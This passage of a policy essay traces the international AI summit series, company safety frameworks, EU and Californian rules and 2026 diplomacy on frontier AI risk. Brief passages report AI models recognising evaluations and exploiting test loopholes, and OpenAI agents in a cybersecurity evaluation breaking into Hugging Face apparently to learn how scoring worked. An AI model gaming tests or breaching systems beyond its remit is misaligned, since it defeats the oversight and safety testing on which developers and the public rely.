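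That is a good defence of Anthropic's candour but not of the Seoul commitments, because the clause on stopping makes no exception when a company's competitors press ahead. Anthropic followed the rule that companies should explain their revisions, but dropped the strongest promise in its own policy. By Zhu's count, its explanation also left out 27 of 86 material changes altogether. Anthropic has since issued three smaller revisions, each with a copy marking every edit.

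### What Europe and California made binding

By then, legislators had turned parts of the Seoul approach into law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies must show that they comply, either by signing a code of practice completed in July 2025 or in another way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares these rules with the Seoul promises.

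| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one before the Paris summit | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Write one, publish it and comply with it |
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets measurable risk tiers, at least one of which its model has not reached | The company describes how it sets and assesses them |
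| Revisions | Explain them publicly | Review every year; send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a list of changes | Publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within two days for lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
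| Enforcement | None | The AI Act's obligations bind whether or not a company signs | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |

Legislators in both places required companies to write frameworks and explain revisions, and added a duty to report incidents. They let companies choose most of the thresholds, so they did not settle the question that governments had abandoned after Seoul. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to have a policy, publish it and follow it. A weak framework is easier to follow than a demanding one, so the law may discourage ambitious promises. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

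The EU code and California's law both cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU code also covers harmful manipulation. Loss of control had disappeared from the summit declarations by February 2025, but within a year it was in European guidance and Californian law. New York has passed a law very similar to California's, which takes effect in January 2027 and carries fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Legislators in seven other states have introduced comparable bills, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*.

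It is harder to tell how much of this came from Seoul. Anthropic credits company frameworks, including its own, with informing the rules in California, New York and Europe. It has an interest in that claim, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. The basic idea started with a company, since Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before Bletchley. The summits got more companies to adopt it, and legislators can more easily require a document that a dozen developers already have.

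These laws are also some evidence against the sceptics' view that governments never shared an agenda, since a binding duty on frontier risk now exists on both sides of the Atlantic. But in the United States the duty comes from states, not the federal government, and at least one leading developer wanted it. The evidence of governments' conviction would be stronger if national governments had imposed the duty against the companies' wishes.

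The legal duties have not yet made revisions easier to follow. Zhu found that companies left 60 per cent of material changes unclear in the three explained revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67 per cent in the five after it, though the difference means little with so few revisions. Zhu suggests requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Neither the EU nor California requires this, so a company can comply with a general explanation.

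### The New Delhi pledges

On 19 February 2026, companies made new promises in New Delhi under a similar name, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's list of participants includes seven companies that had signed at Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen also took part.

Under the first of two pledges, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second pledge is to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on datasets and benchmarks, but participants can choose their own tools and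 methods.

Both pledges are useful. Ministers need better evidence about jobs than companies have usually given them, and a model that works well in English may give poor medical advice in another language. Testing in more languages could also improve safety if developers use it to check whether safeguards still work. But the New Delhi pledges commit companies only to collecting information. They set no thresholds or conditions for holding back a model, although companies had promised at Seoul to identify severe risks and stop if they could not control them.

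*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of this reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell was more hopeful and saw the pledges as a possible first step towards binding agreements. The new pledges did not cancel the old ones, and the seven returning signatories all had safety frameworks. But India could have used the summit to ask the other signatories where theirs were.

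### How the scientific report grew and narrowed

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the scientific report had accomplished a great deal quickly, but that its scope was narrow, its set of participants limited, and its short initial mandate close to its end. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Its contributors came from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

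A second edition followed in February 2026, in time for New Delhi. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still cite the leaders at Bletchley as the source of their mandate. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- malicious use, which covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
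- malfunctions, which include unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks, meaning effects on labour markets and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, citing the Bletchley Declaration in support. This narrowed the report's scope while the summit hosts were widening their agenda. The report's categories are still broader than the original British pairing of misuse and loss of control because they include jobs.

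The scientific report found that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This directly affects the company commitments, because a company might sincerely report that its model was below a threshold the model had in fact crossed.

### Which governments still support it

For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of the expert advisory panel. The 29 include Mexico, New Zealand and every country that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit except the United States, which had supported the first edition but declined to support the second. China, India and Brazil nominated members although they do not belong to the network of testing institutes.

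Nominating an expert commits a government to very little. Panel members only give technical advice, Bengio and the other writers decide what to publish, and governments need not accept the report's conclusions. Even so, more than two years after Bletchley, 27 of the 28 original signatories were still willing to be associated with a report on frontier risk, which suggests they had not simply lost interest.

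Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced the New Delhi Declaration, wrote one of the forewords. He drew attention to "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments", called safety and security critical priorities, and said India had a key role in global safety efforts. The declaration, announced a few weeks later, contained none of this. The contrast suggests that the Indian government left the subject out so that as many countries as possible would endorse the declaration, not because it rejected the subject.

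Britain still has a large part in the report. AISI provides most of the secretariat, alongside Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the British government owns the copyright. The report's survival is therefore good evidence of Britain's commitment, but weaker evidence that the Bletchley framing can last without Britain.

The report's influence outside Britain is a better sign that it lasted. In July 2026, officials and experts discussed it at a private meeting, which Tanner and colleagues summarised. Speakers said that California's incident-reporting rules draw partly on the report and that its three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. The summary doesn't name the speakers or any Chinese statute, so the claim about China needs confirmation. If it is correct, the report has shaped rules in a country that the hosts kept out of the leaders' session at Seoul.

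### The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs

The United Nations now has a scientific panel of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions. The panel presented its first report in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states.

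Both reports cover biological risks, disruption to jobs and threats to people's autonomy, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Bengio and Ressa also declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. But the UN panel's report is much broader, covering seven areas that include human rights, culture, child safety and the environment. It emphasises the concentration of AI development, finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent.

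This division of labour was partly deliberate. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a narrower focus would let their report complement the UN panel's work. Developing countries get a scientific body that covers the subjects many of them put first, while the older report can stay focused on frontier risk. The arrangement also partly answers the complaint that the Bletchley process included too few countries.

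The UN panel would not fully replace the older report if Britain stopped supporting it. The panel's members have a three-year remit and must divide their attention between frontier risk and other subjects. In their first report, however, they warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

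## What caused the shift

By February 2026, a scientific report, a dozen company frameworks and some new laws addressed frontier risk, but the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi did not. Possible causes include the hosts, the new governments in Washington and London, the demands of countries without frontier companies, and the weakness of the original agreement. Several of these may have worked together, but they would have taken effect at different times, so the dates help to separate them.

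### The title changed before either election

Neither the British nor the American election of 2024 can explain why France's summit did not have "Safety" in its title, because the name was in use before both. The clearest evidence is the last paragraph of the Seoul Declaration, which leaders adopted on 21 May 2024. In the copy on the Australian Government website, they "look forward to our third gathering at the upcoming AI Action Summit". Ministers used the same name twice the next day. British voters replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives with Keir Starmer's Labour government in July, and Americans elected Donald Trump in November. The Biden administration had signed the declaration, and the original British copy (UK government, 2024) carries a label attributing it to the Sunak government.

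The word "safety" had disappeared even earlier from the title of the Seoul summit, although its co-host, Britain, had created the AI Safety Summit. *Next AI summit to be hosted by UK and South Korea* (Landi, 2024) reported the plans for the Seoul event on 12 April. The UK government's official announcement, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, calls it the "AI Seoul Summit" and adds innovation and the equal sharing of benefits to its subjects.

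A summit's title is weak evidence of what will be discussed there. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* still said that discussions would "focus on AI safety", and ministers at Seoul wrote the most detailed account of frontier risk in the series. But when the summit closed, Sunak's government said the Paris meeting would address how people across the world could realise AI's benefits, and did not mention AI's risks. This was six weeks before the government lost office.

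| Change | Date | British prime minister | US president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and South Korea announce the "AI Seoul Summit" | April 2024 | Sunak | Biden |
| Leaders adopt three goals and refer to the "AI Action Summit" | May 2024 | Sunak | Biden |
| French preparatory groups start meeting | Summer 2024 | Sunak, then Starmer | Biden |
| Britain and the United States decline to sign in Paris | February 2025 | Starmer | Trump |
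| Britain renames its institute | February 2025 | Starmer | Trump |
| The United States renames its institute | June 2025 | Starmer | Trump |

Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, said in a podcast interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* that safety tends to focus on risks and so stops people from being "on the front foot". She said France "wanted something else", and chose "action" because after two summits the hosts had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". This French preference matches the views of the national AI commission she had led. The French may also have been preparing for a Trump victory, though that is not the reason she gave.

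### What the elections do explain

If the Trump administration caused the shift, most of the changes should have come after it took office in January 2025. Many of the changes in US policy did, including the refusal to sign in Paris, the new name and duties of the US institute, and the decision not to support the second scientific report. Vance's speech in Paris also fits this explanation. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* covers this period under the heading "Then came Trump and Paris", but the same passage says Macron had wanted to broaden the agenda to subjects such as climate change and energy use.

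In a post that includes figures from August 2024, Whitfield complained that France had reduced safety to a track on "AI Trust". He attributed the decision to the French commission's report, which estimated that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's GDP over a decade and called for "de-demonizing" the technology. The main features of the Paris programme were therefore in place while Biden was still president.

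US policy may still have affected the mood at the Paris summit. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), EU leaders made clear there that competition was now their main concern. Macron promised to simplify European rules and said "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". American deregulation probably made that argument more urgent. But European leaders also wanted investment for its own sake, and the statement they agreed on before Vance arrived already left out frontier risk.

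The change of government in London explains less of the shift. Starmer's government put more weight on growth, and its AI Action Plan "scarcely mentioned safety", according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. But Sunak had also promised jobs and investment and declined to rush into regulation. Labour renamed AISI seven months after taking office but less than four weeks after Trump took office, so the timing fits American influence better than a change of party. Britain also began losing influence over the summit agenda when it stopped hosting, before Labour came to power.

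### How a chair shapes an agenda

Much of the research on this kind of influence concerns the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet and governments take turns to hold the presidency for six months. Scholars used to think the job brought a lot of responsibility and little power. Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, disagreed and distinguished three ways in which a chair can shape an agenda. Riishøj (2004), in *Agenda-Shaping Powers, EU Enlargement and Danish Council Presidency*, gives short definitions of each, and all three are easy to find in the AI summits:

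- Agenda-setting means introducing a new issue. South Korea and Britain did this with innovation and inclusivity, and France with the future of work.
- Agenda-structuring means giving more or less emphasis to an issue that is already there. France kept safety on the programme, but only within one workstream out of five.
- Agenda exclusion means actively keeping an issue out. The clearest candidate is the plan for risk thresholds, which was due for discussion before Paris and which the French organisers left out of the statement.

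As host at Bletchley, Britain introduced frontier risk, gave it most of the programme, and left bias and mass automation to other forums. Later hosts used the same powers to move the agenda away from frontier risk.

Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, argues that other governments allow this because they need someone to limit the agenda, since a meeting where everyone can add items soon becomes unmanageable. The government that does this job learns more than any other about what each delegation would accept, and it controls the procedure, including which draft the others negotiate from. It can use both advantages to help the group or itself. Where the chair rotates, governments tend to tolerate some self-interest because each will get a turn.

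Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, tested part of this theory. He measured how long the Council's working parties met on each policy area every month from 1995 to 2014, and found that in almost all areas the share of meeting time varied considerably from one presidency to the next. He did not measure what each government wanted, so this does not prove that governments were pursuing their own priorities. But if the shares had stayed the same across presidencies, that would have cast doubt on the theory.

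Häge also explains why governments object less to a chair's choice of subjects than to its choice of words. A biased compromise text leaves some government definitely worse off, but no government obviously loses when an issue gets less time. In the EU, the next presidency can also restore the issue within six months. The Paris summit followed this pattern, as the United States and Britain objected to the statement's wording, but no Bletchley signatory is known to have insisted on covering frontier risk.

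Häge also reports a contrary finding by Alexandrova and Timmermans, that holding the presidency made no difference to a country's influence on the agenda of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. The European Council resembles an AI summit more than a working party does. But much of its agenda comes from permanent institutions, while the host of an AI summit starts with an almost blank one.

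### A series without a charter or a secretariat

Tallberg's 2002 paper also lists the rules that can restrain a chair. Some determine who becomes chair, some define what the chair may do, and others let the group monitor and penalize the chair. The EU has all three kinds. Its treaties guarantee equal rotation of the presidency, any member state can demand that the Council discuss an item, and a permanent secretariat keeps the records and advises each presidency.

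The AI summits have no charter, no fixed membership and no permanent secretariat. Each host has chosen the guests and written the programme, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing the next host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford memo, observed that the summits' focus had "largely followed the host country's national priorities".

Commitments could easily lapse because the summits had no permanent staff to follow up on them, for example by requesting the proposals on risk thresholds or reporting that none had arrived. Hosts also did not inherit an agenda, so an issue that one host left out would not automatically return at the next summit. A dissatisfied government could refuse to sign a declaration, but that would not restore a missing paragraph. Earlier summit programmes did little to constrain later ones because a programme is easy to rewrite.

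The hosts' control of the agenda therefore fits the timing of the changes better than either election does. Each change in the programme came with a new host and suited that host's plans for its own economy. This explanation does not show why all of the changes went in the same direction. If hosts were only pursuing their own interests, one of them might have wanted to return frontier risk to the agenda.

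### Pressure from countries without frontier companies

The timing of the shift is evidence against the explanation that the hosts were responding to the many countries that use AI but do not build the leading models. The agenda widened at Seoul even though those countries had less representation among the leaders there than at Bletchley. The leaders who adopted the three-goal formula came from ten rich countries and the EU, with nobody from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The guest list for the ministers' meeting was close to Bletchley's. Far more countries came to Paris, but France had chosen the summit's title and themes before their delegations arrived.

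After Bletchley, Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor of technology and development, told Science in Parliament that she hoped Britain's new institute would consider what makes AI safe in low-income countries. The ministers at Seoul called for developing countries to take part in joint efforts and discussions. These calls gave South Korea and France a good argument for a wider agenda, but there is less evidence that they forced either government to widen it.

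They explain much more about New Delhi, where the host itself was making the demand. In a briefing reported by AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*, S. Krishnan of the Indian IT ministry said AI capabilities were increasingly concentrated in a few places and companies.

In a broader form, this explanation also applies to Seoul and Paris. South Korea and France have their own AI developers, but these trail the American leaders, and both governments wanted to catch up. They had more to gain from a summit about adoption and investment, which could produce announcements that voters at home would notice, than from one about restraining the most capable models, which would mostly concern other countries' companies. Three successive hosts shared that incentive, which probably explains why their summits moved in the same direction better than diplomatic pressure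 from poorer countries does.

### Whether the first agreement was too thin

The Bletchley consensus may have been weak from the start. At the next summit, held in Seoul six months later and before any government had changed, leaders left out Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm, and no delegation is known to have objected. Britain had pitched the later meetings as safety summits, but it evidently had no agreement strong enough to bind their hosts.

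Ministers at Seoul agreed on a fuller description of the danger than Bletchley's. Governments seem to have agreed that frontier risk existed, but much less on how much it mattered compared with growth, jobs or access. Kamala Harris had raised that disagreement on the opening day at Bletchley. The limited consensus explains why hosts could change the subject so easily, but the turn to investment and development in particular has to be explained by what the hosts wanted.

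The hosts were therefore probably the main cause of the change in the summits, and they were able to make it because the agreement was weak. Trump's election came too late to start that change, but it is the most likely cause of what happened to the American institute and may have influenced what happened to the British one.

### What the Oxford Martin memo proposed

In *The AI Summit Series*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI before the Paris summit, Lucia Velasco warned that the scope had grown with each meeting, leaving less continuity and more overlap with other forums. Velasco, an economist who had advised Spanish prime ministers, expected senior figures to stop coming unless the series offered something distinct. Her warning about continuity has held up better than her prediction about attendance. Attendance kept rising after Paris, reaching 300,000 in New Delhi, though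 most of that crowd were not the senior figures she meant.

In January 2025 she and 29 co-authors set out a remedy in the memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The group included Yoshua Bengio, researchers from Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley as Sunak's adviser. They had three main proposals:

- A separate track on advanced AI. A core group of countries would control its agenda, with the leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. The host would run a second, more open track on AI in the public interest. Political declarations would concentrate on the first track.
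- Joint planning by three successive hosts. The previous, current and next hosts would work from a roadmap covering several years. The core group would choose hosts two years ahead, from countries bidding within a rotating region.
- A small, semi-permanent staff. It would keep records and support each host in turn, without becoming a large bureaucracy.

The memo also recommended smaller meetings between the annual summits so that officials could check progress on earlier promises. Such a meeting might have made the thresholds harder to forget.

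The idea of three hosts planning together comes from the EU, which has struggled with the same problem for decades. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) describes a 1979 report of a "virtual breakdown in Council work" under some bad presidencies. Successive presidencies began cooperating formally in 1981, at first on foreign policy. Governments adopted three-country teams in 2006, and these teams now write an 18-month programme. Even so, *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (Vaznonytė, 2022) finds that the rotating chair is still important in managing the Council's agenda.

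Joint planning by itself would probably not have preserved the Bletchley agenda. Before Paris, the three hosts would have been South Korea (with Britain), France and India, and only Britain had made frontier risk its main subject. France and India did cooperate as co-chairs of the Paris summit, but they carried forward the new agenda. The separate track would have made more difference, because no single host could have removed it.

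### Progress by July 2026

On 15 July 2026, fourteen researchers, many of them from the original group, reviewed progress in a follow-up to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credited the summits with growing participation and with naming hosts through 2028, when the United Arab Emirates will follow Switzerland. But they found that the summits still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited their long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, coordinated agendas and a more durable secretariat, so that wider public engagement would not come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance".

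Only the timetable had clearly improved. The ITU's 2025 report used the heading "Formalizing Global AI Summit Series", but although the next two hosts were known, no rules bound them. After New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative was still asking in its *Reflections and Recommendations* how governments would choose future hosts and coordinate themes. It also wanted governments to check progress on past commitments before announcing new ones.

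Outside groups have begun to do some of a secretariat's work. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* promises regular calls from spring 2026 to help the non-profit's partners prepare for the next summit. Such calls are useful, but Partnership on AI cannot require a government to explain what happened to a commitment it made.

People who welcomed the wider agenda also have reason to want more structure, because without firmer rules a future host could drop development from the agenda as easily as France dropped loss of control. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, a critique from Delhi, argues that keeping the needs of the "Global Majority" (roughly, the developing world) at the centre of AI governance depends on the "architecture of the Summits". It also criticises organisers for giving civil society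 and academics only a limited role.

### Who would belong to the core group

The most serious objection to the Oxford plan is that a core group of leading AI states would lack legitimacy. The memo acknowledges that critics could see such a body as "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else. It lists 15 countries and the European Union as possible members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all signed the Bletchley Declaration, would lose their place in the main negotiation. The group would also choose the hosts, so the exclusion would affect more than one meeting.

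The memo responds that a small group can reach agreements that a universal one can't, and that other countries would still have a say through the second track, which they could join, and through the UN and other bodies, which would continue to deal with AI's wider effects. Membership would depend on criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers and regulatory experience. The group would review these criteria periodically, which could allow new members to join.

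This is a good answer for technical work, such as agreeing on how to test a model, because few governments can do it. It is less convincing for decisions about how much risk is acceptable. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would spread beyond the core group, so a country with no AI developers has as much reason as any to care where the threshold is set. The core group could draft proposals and have all the participating countries debate them before adoption. That would be slower, but it would give excluded governments more say than they have on the second track.

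Wide participation has not served those governments especially well so far either. In New Delhi, 90 countries endorsed a text that mostly took note of voluntary initiatives on access and training. A core group would also have to include both the United States and China to be worth having, but Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi, and Tanner and colleagues report that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure.

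## Whether the return of frontier risk in 2026 owes anything to Bletchley

Three government initiatives on frontier AI risk in 2026 began outside the AI summits. President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to the most capable AI models less than four months after Michael Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi. By the end of November, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asking the G20 to agree that humans must keep control of AI.

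Burnham's proposal owes a good deal to what Britain built in 2023, judging by the wording, institutions and people it borrows. By the same measure, the American order and the US-China talks owe it little. New capabilities and incidents explain why all this happened in 2026 better than anything agreed at Bletchley does.

### A dangerous model in April and a break-in in July

By mid-April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that the law firm Wiggin reported could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". The company withheld it from general release but let selected users test it, including AISI, whose staff found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. In *AI cyber threats*, a ministerial letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a few highly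 skilled criminals, but that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require such skill.

Governments at Bletchley had been "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, and Mythos bore out part of their warning. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, admits that the case for regulating models in 2024 "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities", but argues that those capabilities have since arrived. Predicting the risk correctly does not make Bletchley the cause of the later reaction, however. Any government would worry about a model that could find a way into most of its computers, whether or not it had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

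The second alarm was closer to loss of control. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private expert meeting held that month, where one participant said the breach made it more alarming that outsiders could see so little of how companies manage risk internally.

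The break-in came too late to explain much of the revival and could have influenced only the autumn's diplomacy. The US and Chinese presidents agreed on AI talks in May, Trump signed his order on 2 June, and the G7 met in the middle of that month. Mythos is a more likely cause of Trump's order, which is almost entirely about cybersecurity.

A third worry was about access to models rather than dangerous behaviour. The Trump administration cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model, and Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that this caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI". They feared that the US government might withhold a model they had come to need. This fear is closer to the French and Indian case for wider access than to anything Britain proposed in 2023.

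### An American threshold for cyber skills

Executive Order 14409 gives several agencies 60 days to set up a system for frontier models. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it in some detail:

1. The agencies create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
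2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
3. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

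Developers take part voluntarily. The order adds that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The American order resembles Bletchley in its use of the word "frontier" and in the idea that a government should see a model early. But the Bletchley definition compared models with the most advanced ones of the day, while the order sets a capability threshold. Governments failed to agree on such a threshold after Seoul, and the order sets one for a single country, in secret, and only for hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its own developers, would fall outside the definition unless it was also good at hacking.

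The order does not contain the word "safety". Trump introduces it by attacking the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. CAISI, the American institution whose origins do go back to 2023, is involved only through its parent body. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new access would connect to CAISI's evaluations.

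So the order took little of its wording and almost none of its institutions from Bletchley. It still matters to the argument about the first framing, because Trump had ended the requirement to report safety tests on his first day back in office, and within 17 months he wanted to see the strongest models before most customers did. The British officials who argued in 2023 that governments needed their own knowledge of frontier models seem to have been right, at least about cyber capabilities, but that does not mean he acted because of them.

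### What the G7 and the United Nations put first

When France hosted the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at Évian from 15 to 17 June, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several start-ups to a working lunch with the leaders. The practice goes back to Bletchley, where the first five of those companies joined governments in the session on safety testing. Tanner and colleagues instead trace it to the later Paris summit and call the invitation to Évian unprecedented.

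The lunch, however, was about regulation, networks and infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and their other discussions of AI were mainly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Of these, only information sharing about incidents is close to the frontier agenda. The leaders' texts also left out the G7's own Hiroshima process, although ministers had updated its reporting framework in May. France had again invited the companies without making the dangers of their models the main subject.

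Three weeks later the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, and not out of the summit series. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes, along with the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries that have it and those that do not, and human rights and oversight.

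The organisers spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This result supports the defenders of the New Delhi agenda, because governments put access ahead of safety even in a consultation that India did not run. It also complicates the old complaint against Bletchley. In 2023 trade unions and campaign groups said that Britain was neglecting present harms for the sake of remote ones, but by 2026 most groups outside government wanted safety to be the top priority. They may not have changed their minds, because "safety" in a UN consultation can cover a chatbot that harms a teenager as well as a model that escapes its developers' control. The people who send in submissions are also not a representative sample,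 and a government that ranks safety second does not necessarily dismiss it.

The best evidence that Bletchley influenced discussions at the UN comes from scientific assessments of AI risk. Participants in the July expert meeting thought different forums were converging on the same list of risks, and credited this partly to the International AI Safety Report and partly to the UN's own panel. Some thought the panel had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, while others found the Geneva discussion abstract. Member states have so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

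The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Participants in the expert meeting agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of success, and several doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

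### Washington and Beijing talk about incidents

The US-China talks began with Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models. These would be the first such talks under the Trump administration.

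Both Washington and Beijing had mixed motives for the talks. According to Asia Times, managing the risks of frontier models and protecting intellectual property were together at the top of the agenda. Chinese state media claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage in AI.

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts quoted in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump imposed on American agencies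 a few days later.

An incident channel is a practical measure that no AI summit had produced. The leaders at Seoul had said their institutes might monitor incidents, but China was not among them. The channel's pairing with military communications suggests another origin, the crisis hotline between rival powers. Two governments can use a hotline without agreeing on what each should build, which is probably why this channel was possible.

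The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. They disagreed again in Shenzhen in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

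Trump had still softened a little. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi he said some "joint guardrails" were needed, but didn't describe them. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement also concerns a different danger from the one discussed at Bletchley. It covers militaries deliberately handing decisions to software, whereas the Bletchley governments were worried about systems that slip out of control against their developers' wishes.

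Xi's language comes from a Chinese position that predates Bletchley, though it resembles the language used there in 2023. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, lists several Chinese policy documents that address "technological loss of control". Xi announced the earliest of these, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit.

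The list of contributors to that report gives some support to the other side. It includes Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which were all on the guest list for Bletchley, and two British universities. The report's main writing group came from a Beijing institute that abbreviates its English name to "Beijing-AISI", apparently after the British and American AI safety institutes. These contacts show that Chinese and Western experts have kept talking about loss of control, but not that they persuaded Xi to raise it with Trump.

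### The Manchester Compact

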